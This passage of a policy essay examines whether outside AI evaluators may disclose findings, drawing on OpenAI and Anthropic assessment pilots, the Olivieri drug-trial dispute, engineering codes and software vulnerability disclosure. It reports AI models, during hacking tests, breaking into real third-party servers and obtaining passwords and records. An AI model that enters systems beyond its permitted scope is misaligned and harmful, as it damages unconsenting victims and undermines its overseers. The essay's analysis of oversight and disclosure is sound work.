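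| What the tester may say about redactions | Whether they removed anything important | Whether they occurred and whether findings depend on them | How they affect its conclusions |

Apollo also agreed, unusually, not to publish information from discussions with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how this limits Apollo's conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from an employee's mistaken guess and may make employees more willing to talk. But if an engineer told Apollo that nobody had warned the owner of a hacked server, Apollo could not publish this on the engineer's word alone. The people best placed to confirm it would be the ones who had failed to give the warning.

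These agreements also gave outside evaluators less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators and points out that nobody forced OpenAI to invite them, but agrees that the pilot does not meet the pledge.

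By early December Apollo was complaining too. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that the limits could prevent Apollo from determining whether OpenAI's models can act against users.

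Outsiders cannot settle this dispute without seeing the agreement. They know about the dispute only because Apollo Research had insisted on "meta-transparency", its term for the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also describes the conditions for its six-week project. An ordinary confidentiality agreement might have forbidden Meinke's complaint. But the right to complain did not give Apollo the access it wanted, and a developer less sensitive to criticism could ignore the publicity.

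### The case for secrecy

Some test results would help criminals if published. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends as much transparency as possible but lists material that evaluators should consider withholding. The list includes dangerous technical information and ways around a model's safeguards. It also includes test questions, because a model trained on published questions can score well without the ability the test is meant to measure.

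The guidance suggests giving different amounts of detail to the public, to trusted bodies such as governments, and to developers. A tester could tell the public that a model's safeguards had failed, but show the exact wording that defeated them only to the developer and a government institute. The guidance also recommends that evaluators disclose their relationship with the developer, so that readers can look for bias.

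Developers also want to protect trade secrets, which the Canadian list does not mention. If Anthropic has found ways to make AI research much faster, publishing the details could help every competitor do the same and worsen the acceleration that METR was asked to measure. Keeping such details private may therefore protect both the company's profits and the public. Byrne takes the request for secrecy as more evidence that developers put competition ahead of public safety, which can also be true.

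The company that benefits from secrecy also decides how much is necessary. Charnock and colleagues recommend giving developers a narrowly defined right to redact sensitive information, while evaluators keep editorial control and say whether any redaction affects their conclusions. They also recommend that evaluators publish detailed reports at least quarterly. These proposals would leave open who decides when a developer and an evaluator disagree about whether something is sensitive. An outside arbitrator with access to the full report could decide, though this would add some delay.

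Someone working inside a company will also overhear conversations and see documents unrelated to the assessment. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising evaluators, limiting what they can take away, and requiring a waiting period before they work for a competitor. These measures restrict evaluators, but a developer that feels its information is safe can let them see live systems instead of selected files.

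Secrets can also leak from the tester. METR reported that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March 2026. It said that in May they probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. But a small nonprofit that holds secrets from several competing developers is an attractive target, so a developer may reasonably ask it to hold fewer.

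The people a model has harmed may want secrecy more than anyone else. A transcript of a break-in can contain passwords and customers' names, and publishing it would harm the victims again. Several organisations affected by Anthropic's models asked the company not to name them. These are good reasons to remove victims' details from a public report, but not to withhold those details from the victims themselves.

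### Does METR have the independence and authority it needs?

Gyges argues that METR is too close to Anthropic to check it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges says an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. METR also has only about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands.

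Gyges raises two objections about money. First, METR refuses cash from developers but accepts tokens, their main product. Second, $10 million of METR's recent funding came through a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which had received money from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving's main funders are investors in Anthropic, and its former chief executive now works there.

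METR states on its donation page that it cannot accept donations made by employees of leading AI companies or at their direction. It also says that it reduces conflicts of interest where it can and discloses the rest in its reports. The ban covers a donation from an Anthropic engineer, but apparently not money from Anthropic's investors that arrives through a grant-maker and a research institute. This indirect funding is a weaker link than a direct payment, and Gyges admits having no proof that anyone intended the money to reach METR, but readers should still know about it.

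The free credits are easier to defend. METR cannot pay salaries with them, and if it had paid for the $400,000 of credits it used at OpenAI, the company would have made money from an investigation into itself. But the developer could make the investigation much harder by withdrawing the credits. An agreement could reduce this risk by guaranteeing the evaluator a fixed amount in advance, to use as it chooses.

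Social ties are harder to avoid. Few people know how to evaluate the most capable models, and many of them have worked together, so a government regulator would have to recruit from much the same group. But both the regulator and METR could keep staff off work involving companies where they have close friends or former partners, and METR could publish how often it does this.

METR's behaviour since Gyges wrote in September is some evidence of its independence. In November, METR said publicly that Anthropic had withheld most of the best evidence and had plausibly crossed its own warning threshold. An evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic would not have written that. Gyges' point about authority is stronger. METR could not make Anthropic publish the evidence, though it had never claimed to be a regulator.

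Evaluators can also have independence and authority but lack competence or influence. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if developers give the findings little weight in their decisions.

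### Can an evaluator warn a victim without permission?

The terms that METR, Apollo, Anthropic and OpenAI have made public do not appear to let an evaluator alert a harmed third party, the police or a regulator without the developer's consent. Some laws protect certain reports to authorities regardless of what a contract says, and the full contracts may allow more than the public terms do. The public terms mostly cover how reports are published, and a statement about redactions does not help someone who is unaware that a model has broken into their server.

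Proposals for better terms have a similar gap. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators take serious concerns first to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board or another oversight body. In time, they would also like evaluators to take particularly serious problems to a government body as a last resort. This process is sensible for correcting a company's safety practices but too slow to help someone who needs to change a password. The Canadian guidance does not list victims among the recipients of a tester's information, probably because it concerns test results and not accidents.

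At OpenAI, the investigators' lack of clear permission to warn affected parties seems to have done no harm. Hugging Face had detected the break-in itself, and OpenAI said it was notifying the owners of the other services. But the investigators were reading around 1,300 long transcripts, with help from AI agents that were often unreliable. One of them could have found that a model had also entered a small charity's mailing list, and that the charity was missing from OpenAI's list of affected services. The investigator would have told OpenAI, which would probably have called the charity that day. But if OpenAI's lawyers had wanted two weeks to decide, the investigator would have had no clear right to warn the charity directly.

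A short clause could require the evaluator to tell the developer immediately about any apparent break-in, and allow it to warn the victim if the developer had not done so within, for example, 48 hours. The evaluator could reveal what the model had accessed, when, and how to stop further damage, but not the model's name or how it worked. If the evaluator could not identify the victim, it could give the same information to the national cyber-security agency.

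Developers have some fair objections. The evaluator might mistake a practice server for a real one, or warn a victim before investigators had copied the evidence. The victim might then guess which developer was responsible and tell a reporter. The 48 hours would give the developer time to correct a mistake and preserve evidence, and if the developer warned the victim itself, the evaluator would not call. The developer could still face news coverage or a lawsuit from the victim. Developers would understandably want to control the warning because of that risk, which is also a good reason for the evaluator not to leave the decision entirely to them.

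## Nancy Olivieri: a drug tester who broke a confidentiality clause

In 1996 a drug company in Toronto tried to stop Nancy Olivieri, a haematologist at the city's Hospital for Sick Children, from warning people about a danger she had found while testing its product. Olivieri treated patients with thalassaemia major, an inherited blood disease. They need regular transfusions, which gradually load the liver and heart with iron. To remove the iron, patients had to infuse deferoxamine under the skin for eight hours or more on most days, and those who stopped risked an early death. Since 1989 Olivieri had been studying deferiprone, an experimental drug that patients could swallow.

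### Two trials and two contracts

Canada's Medical Research Council declined to fund a larger trial alone and suggested finding a company to share the cost. Apotex, a manufacturer of generic drugs, agreed. In April 1993 Olivieri and her colleague Gideon Koren signed a contract with Apotex for a trial that would randomly assign patients to deferiprone or the standard drug. Clause 7 required them to keep everything they learned secret until a year after the agreement ended, except for what a regulator needed to approve the drug. They could not publish anything without Apotex's written approval.

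The fullest account of what followed is *The Olivieri Report* (2001), by a committee of inquiry that the Canadian Association of University Teachers (CAUT) set up. The committee compared the contract with the trial's protocol, the scientific plan that the hospital's research ethics board had approved. Under the protocol, Apotex could review publications but not stop them, and the investigators had to report adverse reactions to the board. The board never read the contract, so it did not know that Apotex could forbid some of the disclosures the protocol required. The clause did not break any local rule, because the University of Toronto let sponsors ban publication for 12 months.

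Olivieri also continued her original study of long-term patients, with deferiprone that Apotex supplied free. That study had no formal contract until October 1995, and the contract she then signed had no confidentiality clause. She later found both of the drug's suspected dangers in that study's data, so CAUT concluded that Apotex had no contractual basis for forbidding her to disclose them. Her lawyers never used this argument. Her first warnings to patients probably did not breach Clause 7, but she did break it in December 1996, when she presented results from the randomised trial at a conference.

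### Apotex ends the trials

By early 1996 deferiprone seemed to be losing its effect in many long-term patients. Olivieri told Apotex in February. Its vice-president, Michael Spino, disagreed with her interpretation and asked her to present the data to the ethics board as an interim report on variability in patients' responses. She refused and sent the board her own report in March. In April the board's chair directed her to rewrite the consent forms and to inform the Canadian regulator and the patients' other doctors. Spino objected that the full board should examine the evidence first. The chair replied that he had to protect patients, which meant disclosing unexpected findings.

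Olivieri submitted the new consent forms on 20 May. Four days later Apotex ended both trials, demanded its drug back from the hospital pharmacy, and threatened legal action if she told patients or anyone else her conclusions. In June, Spino wrote to one of Olivieri's collaborators that Apotex "could not allow such information to be transmitted to patients." The company's explanations in 1996 centred on the consent forms, but in 1998 it told regulators that it had stopped the trials mainly because Olivieri had violated the protocol.

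Stopping the trials also cut off patients' access to deferiprone. In June, the university's dean of medicine negotiated an arrangement in which Apotex would supply the drug to patients who seemed to benefit, and Olivieri would prescribe it only to those who knew of the new risk and accepted it. She informed patients of the risk in July, about five months after she had told Apotex, and informed the regulator in August.

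In February 1997 Olivieri and a liver pathologist found signs that deferiprone might also worsen liver scarring (fibrosis). She promptly told her patients and advised them to stop taking it. Apotex sent more legal warnings, and on her lawyers' advice she withdrew several conference papers. She then learned that Koren and an Apotex employee were going to tell a conference in Malta that the drug was safe and effective, so she presented her findings there too.

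### The disagreement about deferiprone

Apotex had a reasonable scientific case. A frightening consent form could drive patients away from the only drug some of them would take reliably. Doctors at other trial sites did not think Olivieri's finding serious enough to report to their ethics boards, although their patients had not taken the drug for as long. In July 1996 a panel of four experts convened by Apotex favoured the company's interpretation, but two of them later made public statements that cast doubt on it. An English group studying long-term use reported the same year that deferiprone alone kept iron at a safe level in only a minority of patients.

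In August 1998 Olivieri and her co-authors published *Long-term safety and effectiveness of iron-chelation therapy with deferiprone for thalassemia major* in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They reported on 18 patients who had taken deferiprone for an average of 4.6 years. Seven had liver iron above the level associated with heart disease and early death. Fibrosis had progressed in five of the 14 deferiprone patients whose biopsies they could compare over time, and in none of 12 patients on the standard drug.

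The evidence for the fibrosis result was weak. According to the review *Objectives and Methods of Iron Chelation Therapy*, an editorial published with the paper noted that the researchers had not assigned patients to the two drugs at random. The deferiprone group had also started with more than twice as much iron in the liver, which can itself cause scarring. In *Lack of progressive hepatic fibrosis during long-term therapy with deferiprone*, Guido and colleagues (2002) compared biopsies from 56 patients before and after treatment and found no evidence that the drug made fibrosis worse.

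Olivieri's original worry, that deferiprone fails to control iron in many patients, has more support but is still disputed. *Single-center retrospective study of the effectiveness and toxicity* (Olivieri, Sabouhanian and Gallie, 2019) examined patient records at a Toronto clinic. Average liver iron rose from 10 to 18 milligrams per gram during treatment with deferiprone alone, and fell from 11 to 6 with a newer pill, deferasirox. However, doctors had chosen which drug each patient got, and two of the three authors had been on the same side of the original dispute. Randomised evidence is more favourable to deferiprone. One trial found it no worse than the standard infusion at reducing liver iron, according to Sickle Cell Anemia News' *Ferriprox Safe, Effective Over Long Term at Lowering Patients’ Iron Load*.

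Regulators disagreed about deferiprone too. The European Union approved it in 1999. The US Food and Drug Administration refused in 2009 to approve it as a first-choice treatment, but two years later approved it only for patients for whom other drugs had not worked.

Olivieri was therefore partly right about the drug and perhaps wrong about fibrosis. In CAUT's view, she had a duty to inform participants in 1996 either way, because an investigator needs only a reasonable basis for believing that a risk exists, and participants who don't know about it cannot give informed consent. Telling them was also safer than staying silent, since they could still choose the pill after a false alarm, as some did that summer, but without a warning they could have spent years accumulating iron.

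### The inquiries reach opposite conclusions

The hospital commissioned a review from Arnold Naimark of the University of Manitoba, who reported in December 1998 that Olivieri had failed to notify the ethics board of the second risk. A committee of the hospital's doctors then investigated her treatment of patients without showing her the testimony against her. In April 2000 the hospital publicly referred its concerns to the university and to the College of Physicians and Surgeons of Ontario, which licenses the province's doctors.

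The CAUT committee cleared her in October 2001. It found that she had not been required to report the second risk to the ethics board, because both trials had ended nine months earlier and the patients were no longer research subjects. It also found that the previous inquiries had relied on incorrect testimony, including false testimony from Koren. The hospital and the university had already disciplined Koren for sending anonymous letters that disparaged Olivieri and her supporters. He had denied writing them until DNA evidence identified him.

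CAUT had taken up Olivieri's case in 1998, so it was not a neutral sponsor. But the three members worked without pay, according to CAUT's *Supplement to the Report of the Committee of Inquiry*, and they made CAUT stay out of the dispute until they had finished. They also criticised CAUT for helping her too late. Their main advantage over Naimark was having Olivieri's documents, which he lacked because she had refused to take part in his review. The College's complaints committee cleared her as well, in December 2001.

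### What protected Olivieri, and what didn't

The ethics board gave Olivieri her best early protection. Its chair had told her in writing to inform patients, so she could present each disclosure as following an instruction rather than choosing to defy a sponsor. But the board had authority only while the trial continued, and Apotex could end the trial at any time.

The Canadian Medical Protective Association, a mutual organisation that defends doctors in legal disputes, paid for Olivieri's lawyers. Their job was to limit her legal risk, which did not always mean getting the warning out. They advised her to write to Apotex and wait for an answer before telling anyone else. The Association agreed to cover her for informing the regulator before it agreed to cover her for informing other scientists. Her legal cover often determined when she spoke and to whom.

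The hospital did not promise to back Olivieri against an Apotex lawsuit until 25 January 1999, less than three weeks after removing her as director of her clinical programme. The university's dean asked Apotex to stop its threats, without success. The university was also negotiating a donation from Apotex, which by 1998 was planned at $20 million for the university and $10 million for its teaching hospitals. CAUT warned that administrators seeking a donation may find it hard to stay objective about the donor's dispute with a researcher. However, the university's president mediated the January 1999 agreement that restored her authority.

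Four colleagues at the hospital supported her publicly and suffered considerably for it. Two eminent haematologists abroad, David Weatherall at Oxford and David Nathan at Harvard, helped persuade her legal defenders to back the December 1996 presentation. They could do this because they understood the science and did not depend on the hospital for their jobs.

In March 2001 the university announced that it and its teaching hospitals would stop accepting research contract clauses that could prevent researchers from disclosing risks. Naylor (2002), then the university's dean of medicine, wrote in *The deferiprone controversy* that Toronto's hospitals were making steady progress with such reforms. CAUT had proposed that every trial contract guarantee investigators the right to tell participants, other doctors, ethics boards, regulators and scientists about risks, while letting companies keep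 details such as a drug's chemical synthesis secret.

CAUT also wanted universities to adopt these terms together, because companies could otherwise take their trials to whichever university demanded the least. AI developers can do the same when they choose among private testers.

### What accountants and engineers may disclose

Olivieri had to work out her position during the dispute, but some professions have written rules for a practitioner who learns of danger or wrongdoing through confidential work. In 2016 the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants added rules on "non-compliance with laws and regulations" (NOCLAR) to its code. The US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) code puts public safety above duties to clients. The Association for Computing Machinery and the IEEE Computer Society published a code for software engineers in 1999.

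| Code | Trigger | Whom to tell first | When outside disclosure is allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountants (NOCLAR) | Actual or suspected law-breaking by a client or people working for it, if the law affects its accounts or is fundamental to its business | The client's management and, where appropriate, its board | When the public interest justifies telling an appropriate authority; immediately, in exceptional cases, if an imminent breach would cause substantial harm |
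| Engineers (NSPE) | Someone overrules the engineer's judgment in circumstances that endanger life or property | The employer or client | In the same circumstances, to any other appropriate authority |
| Software engineers | A reasonable belief that software poses an actual or potential danger to users, the public or the environment | Appropriate people or authorities, in no fixed order | Whenever the danger calls for it |

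The accountants' rules are the most detailed. An accountant considering disclosure outside the client must weigh how serious the harm is, how the client has responded, whether any authority could act on the information, and whether the law would protect the accountant from lawsuits or retaliation. A disclosure made in good faith under these rules does not breach the code's duty of confidentiality. But national law can still forbid it, and the American accountancy institute's version generally allows disclosure only if the client consents or the law requires it.

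These rules would not help the bookkeeper from the first example much. They apply when a client appears to have broken the law, and a model's accidental break-in may not be a crime. They also direct the accountant to an authority rather than the victim. A tester following them might conclude that nobody had committed an offence and say nothing, even though the stolen password still worked.

The engineers' trigger for reporting suits AI testing better because it depends on danger rather than guilt. In a 1989 opinion, NSPE's ethics board considered an engineer who had agreed to keep his inspection of an occupied apartment building confidential. He found the structure sound, but the owner, who planned to sell the building without repairs, told him that its electrical and mechanical systems violated safety codes. The engineer warned the owner and mentioned the problem briefly in his report, but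 told no one else. The board concluded that he should have informed the public authorities, even though the owner had hired him to examine only the structure. A firm hired to measure a model's hacking ability is in a similar position if it discovers that the model has damaged someone's server.

It is less clear whether copied client records count as danger to "life or property". The software engineers' code avoids this problem because its trigger is broader, and it protects confidential information only where secrecy is consistent with the public interest and the law. But the code is vague about whom to tell, and most people who test AI models don't need a licence, so they couldn't lose one for ignoring it.

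### How well does the comparison fit AI testers?

Olivieri had a legal argument that an AI tester would struggle to use. Daniel Soberman, a contract scholar who advised the CAUT committee, considered Clause 7 void to the extent that it stopped a doctor from telling a patient about a significant risk, because the doctor already had a legal duty to the patient. The bookkeeper is a stranger to the testing firm, so a court might be less willing to set aside the firm's contract.

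Morally, though, the bookkeeper's claim is at least as strong as that of Olivieri's patients. The firm helped create the danger to the bookkeeper, who had not consented to it. Olivieri had not made deferiprone dangerous, and her patients had agreed to take an experimental drug and could ask her about it at regular appointments.

As a licensed doctor, Olivieri had professional duties she could cite against Apotex and a mutual organisation to pay her lawyers. But her licence also meant the hospital could refer her to the body that controlled her right to practise, and Apotex used that referral to defend its drug. An AI tester without a licence does not face this kind of complaint, but has no professional rule to cite when a developer demands silence. Licensing testers would provide such a rule, though a licensing body would first need an agreed standard of competent testing, which the field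 does not yet have.

Olivieri's position most resembles an AI evaluator's in her access to evidence. Her Toronto trials were the only ones that measured liver iron and examined liver tissue from the start, so doctors elsewhere were unlikely to find what she found. A testing firm may likewise hold the only network logs that show which server a model entered, though in the Irregular cases Anthropic also had transcripts.

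AI testers also have much less time than Olivieri did. Iron damages organs over years, so she could exchange letters with Apotex for months and still warn patients in time. An intruder can use a stolen password the same afternoon, so a tester has no time for months of letters.

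## How software security came to protect people who report flaws

Security researchers and software companies have argued about secrecy for more than thirty years, often over flaws that criminals could exploit within days. Researchers now have reporting timetables much shorter than Olivieri's exchange of letters with Apotex, and some legal protection if they act in good faith.

### From court orders to rewards

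In the early 1990s, a researcher who told a company about a flaw in its software often heard nothing back. Some researchers began posting full details on public mailing lists such as Bugtraq, which started in 1993. Companies then had to act, but attackers could read the lists too.

Some organizations responded by suing. In 2005 Cisco sued the researcher Michael Lynn over a conference talk about a weakness in its routers, which direct internet traffic. Lynn had resigned from his job to give the talk, and he settled by agreeing not to discuss the weakness again. Three years later, the Boston transit authority sued three MIT students who planned to explain at a conference how to add free credit to its tickets. A judge ordered them not to give the talk, but the organizers had already handed out their slides, and the authority had attached the students' confidential report to its public court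 filing. A second judge ended the order ten days later.

Other companies offered rewards. Netscape paid people who found flaws in its browser in 1995, and Google started paying for flaws in its own products in 2010. In 2016 the US Department of Defense invited hackers to attack some of its public websites, and they found 138 flaws that it accepted as valid. In these schemes, called bug bounties, the organization lists the systems that outsiders may test and the methods they may use. Someone who follows the rules has permission, and acting without permission is the main element of most computer crimes.

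Companies began treating researchers better partly because researchers could publish flaws without their permission. A company that ignored or threatened a researcher might see the flaw posted on Bugtraq the next day, so it was better off cooperating. A contracted evaluator who has signed a confidentiality agreement has given up that bargaining power.

### How coordinated disclosure works

Suppose a researcher discovers that anyone who changes one number in a web address can watch the video from a stranger's doorbell. She confirms this with two doorbells of her own to avoid spying on anyone. She then sends the maker instructions for reproducing the fault and the date she will publish her findings. If nobody answers, she can ask a coordinator to find the right person and pass messages between the two sides. The maker confirms the fault, writes a fix and sends it to customers. She publishes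 on the agreed date so that customers know to install the update and other doorbell makers can look for the same mistake.

The best-known coordinator is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which the US government funded in 1988 after Robert Morris's program disabled much of the early internet. Since 2000, its policy has been to publish flaws 45 days after the first report, even if no fix exists, except in unusual cases. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used products, gives vendors 90 days.

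Project Zero (2019) explains that it sets a deadline for publishing flaws because companies otherwise have little reason to hurry. For more than a decade, its researchers had let companies decide when to publish, and many fixes took over six months and some never came. Companies pay for repairs, while their users bear most of the risk of waiting. Secrecy doesn't keep those users safe, because attackers often find the same flaws independently.

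By July 2025, Project Zero had set 90-day deadlines for 2,131 flaws and had published only 95 of them without a fix available. One company's response also became 40% faster over seven years. Alongside the poor results of the earlier approach, this is reasonable evidence that deadlines helped, but it isn't proof, and a report from Google probably gets more attention than one from a student.

The main objection is that publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers. Project Zero used to reply that turning one of its reports into a working attack took considerable skill. AI has weakened that reply. According to Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, attackers using AI can now work out a flaw almost as soon as they see the fix. But AI also makes attackers more likely to find a flaw before any fix exists, so Project Zero is shortening its deadlines. Companies said that shortening them suddenly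 would expose users while companies were still learning to fix flaws faster, so Project Zero agreed to phase in the change.

Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives similar reasons for shortening the deadlines Anthropic sets when it finds flaws in other people's software.

| Organisation | Deadline for an ordinary flaw | Deadline if attackers are already using it |
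|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | Can be shorter |
| Project Zero | 90 days; 60 from 2 February 2027; 30 from 3 January 2028 | 7 days |
| Anthropic | 90 days; for reports from 1 January 2027, 30 if the flaw is serious and 45 if not | 7 days |

### Announcing a report without its details

On 29 July 2025, Project Zero began a trial in which, within about a week of reporting a flaw, it announces that it has done so. Each announcement gives the recipient of the report, the affected product and the dates of the report and the deadline (Willis, 2025). Project Zero withholds technical details and anything else it thinks would help someone find the flaw. The Record reported that the first six announcements covered two flaws in Microsoft's Windows, one in a Dolby audio decoder and three in an apparently internal Google product.

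The trial was meant for companies that build on other companies' products. A phone maker, for example, may wait months to include a repair that its chip supplier has already written. An early notice gives the phone maker a reason to ask the supplier about it. The security writer Bruce Schneier expressed mixed feelings in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025). But the notices may worry customers, who can't judge how serious a flaw is. Willis accepts that some companies will get unwelcome attention, but argues that software flaws no longer surprise or alarm people. Project Zero has kept the notices in its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* of November 2026.

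A tester could do something similar after an incident at a client it cannot name. Irregular declined to answer on 7 August, but it could have said that it had notified all the developers concerned in late July and would publish what it could by late October. That would have given other testers a reason to check their own networks and committed Irregular to a public deadline.

The notice would have been less useful than Project Zero's, which names the company and the product. It would also have been harder to keep anonymous, since reporters would probably have guessed Google. Every large program has flaws, but a break-in is newsworthy, so even a bare announcement could put a client under pressure.

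Regular reporting would reduce both problems. If every testing firm published a monthly count of incidents, even when it was zero, no firm would draw attention to a particular client with a sudden announcement. A neutral body could combine several firms' counts to make it even harder to guess which client was involved. Developers would have to agree to this in their contracts beforehand, because they would be less likely to give permission after an incident. The owner of a hacked website would still need a private warning long before the monthly count came out.

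### The US promise not to prosecute

Until 2022, researchers in the United States had to trust federal prosecutors not to treat useful security work as hacking. On 19 May that year, the US Department of Justice directed prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Under the policy, research is in good faith if the person accesses the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, works in a way designed to avoid harming anyone, and uses what they learn primarily to make that type of device or service, or its users, safer.

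The doorbell researcher would qualify unless she demanded money from the maker in return for her silence, because the department gives extortion as an example of bad faith. The policy also says that breaking a website's terms of service is not enough on its own for a federal charge. That should reassure an uninvited evaluator who sends a chatbot thousands of automated questions against its terms.

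The definition fits a testing accident badly, because the firm whose model entered the bookkeeper's server was not testing the bookkeeper's security and gained access by mistake. Another part of the policy would help such a firm more. In it, the Department of Justice commits not to charge anyone with unauthorised access unless they knew the facts that made it unauthorised. That covers an engineer who thought the server was part of the exercise, but not one who reads in the log that the server is real and lets the model continue.

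Federal prosecutors must follow the policy and consult the department's computer-crime specialists before bringing any CFAA charge. If the specialists advise against a charge, the prosecutor must inform the deputy attorney general and sometimes get approval. These are real safeguards, but the policy is only a department's instruction to its own lawyers. A later attorney general can withdraw it without Congress, and state prosecutors can still use their own computer-crime laws.

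The policy does not bind private plaintiffs either, because the department cannot waive the right to sue that the CFAA gives to victims. JD Supra warned researchers that the policy does not affect their civil liability. A developer embarrassed by a test could still sue the tester, and a small research group might withdraw its findings because it could not afford a legal defense.

Prosecutors in other countries apply their own laws, so a researcher in Leeds who tests a server in Ohio could comply with the American policy and still commit an offence under Britain's Computer Misuse Act. CyberUp, which campaigns to reform that Act, praised the American policy for focusing on researchers' intentions.

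### Europe makes manufacturers report

While the American policy protects people who choose to report flaws, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires some companies to report them. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers of hardware and software sold in the EU have had to report any flaw in their products that attackers are actively exploiting, and any severe incident affecting the products' security.

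The manufacturer must send an early warning to a national cyber-incident team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation. It must send a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of having a fix or workaround. It must also tell affected users about the problem and what they can do about it. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

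The Act puts this duty on manufacturers, not on people who test their products. Testers may report flaws or incidents voluntarily without taking on new obligations. It is also unclear whether the duty would cover the 2026 break-ins. The Act counts a flaw as actively exploited when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission, and a model that attacks a real company by mistake is hard to describe as a malicious actor. A chatbot that people use only through a website may also fall outside the Act, which mostly covers products and the online services those products need to function.

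The Act is still a useful model for AI testing because it shows that a legislature can require a first warning within a day, before anyone knows all the facts. A developer that needs several weeks to investigate a break-in could send a two-line warning in the meantime.

### Cathedral and Anthropic disagree about good faith

In October 2026, the security startup Cathedral announced that its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's internal business systems in less than 12 hours. Four former employees of the Department of Government Efficiency, a Trump administration cost-cutting body, had founded Cathedral a few months earlier. Cathedral was testing under Anthropic's bug-bounty programme, so it had permission to look for flaws as long as it followed the programme's rules.

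The agents got in through third-party software that Anthropic used for administration and sales. Cathedral says they reached meeting transcripts, salaries, details of job offers and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic confirmed access to a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, which held some business contact details and basic account records. Anthropic said Cathedral had not reached the company's source code, its model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) or customers' conversations with Claude.

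Anthropic accused Cathedral of breaking some of the bounty rules, failing to disclose everything it had done inside Anthropic's systems and exaggerating the implications for national security. Cathedral replied that it had followed good research practice and kept its data access to an absolute minimum. These details come from Chowdhary's *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (2026) and 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese news report based on The Washington Post's account.

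The figure of 12 hours may not cover all of Cathedral's attempts. Anthropic says that Cathedral spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software before it tried the outside products. The 12 hours would fit that account if Cathedral started counting when it changed its approach.

Alex Stamos, a security executive who reviewed Cathedral's draft report at the Post's invitation, thought the researchers had found a major problem and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better. But a researcher can find a real flaw and still behave badly afterwards. To prove that a flaw exposes data, a researcher might need to read one harmless record. Reading a hundred salaries would intrude on the employees, who had not agreed to any test. Nobody outside the two companies can tell how much Cathedral read, because neither has published the logs.

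Both companies also have an interest in their own version of events. Cathedral sells security tools to companies and to the US government, so an alarming report is good advertising. Anthropic wrote the rules it accuses Cathedral of breaking, and the accusation draws attention away from Anthropic's own weak security. The accusation could also matter legally, because a bounty programme usually gives permission only to people who follow its rules. A researcher who breaks one may lose that permission and be treated as an ordinary intruder. An independent arbitrator who could read both companies' logs would be better placed than either of them to settle the dispute.

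If Cathedral did hide some of its activity, Anthropic has a strong complaint, because a company cannot be sure it has repaired the damage unless it knows everything an intruder did. The owners of the websites that Claude entered during Irregular's tests likewise depended on Anthropic for a full account of what Claude had done.

Anthropic said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it had cut off the access the same day. It informed federal officials and switched off the affected software until the suppliers confirmed they had fixed it. Cathedral notified the suppliers and did not name them publicly. No lawsuit appears to have followed. The system therefore handled the flaw fairly well, since the suppliers fixed it within weeks, but it did not settle the argument about the researchers' conduct.

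### Where the precedent fits AI harm, and where it fails

AI testers could most usefully borrow the fixed publication date. If a contract lets the tester publish after 60 days unless the developer identifies specific secrets to remove, the developer can no longer block a report by not replying.

People who set deadlines assume that the maker can repair the product. A programmer can often fix the doorbell by changing a few lines of code, but no particular line makes a model attack a company it believes to be real. The developer can retrain the model, add a filter or withdraw the model from sale, but the behaviour may return in a different form. If anyone can download the model, the developer can't recall the existing copies. Project Zero's newest policy works better here than its earlier ones. Project Zero now publishes on the fixed date whether or not a repair exists, so nobody has to agree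 on what counts as fixed.

Models from several developers may also share a flaw. If one wording defeats the safeguards of four chatbots, a tester who tells only one developer leaves the others exposed. Security researchers faced the same problem with Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in several manufacturers' processors that became public in 2018. Project Zero extended its deadline to 216 days while the companies prepared their defences. Coordinating many companies tends to require longer secrecy, and each additional company could leak the flaw. Irregular warned its other clients much faster, but it only had to tell them to check an internet connection.

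Even the seven-day deadline for flaws under attack would leave the bookkeeper's stolen password working for a week. The bookkeeper might not get a warning, because coordinated disclosure is designed to inform the maker. By default, Project Zero refuses to share unpublished reports with organisations that a flaw affects. It has found that wider sharing leads to leaks, slower repairs and inconsistent decisions about whom to include.

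Those are good reasons for keeping quiet about a flaw in a program that millions of people use, but they don't apply to telling one bookkeeper what happened on one server, because that gives an attacker nothing to use against anybody else. If the model got in through an unknown flaw in the bookkeeper's accounting program, the tester could warn the bookkeeper at once and send the technical details to the program's maker with a seven-day deadline.

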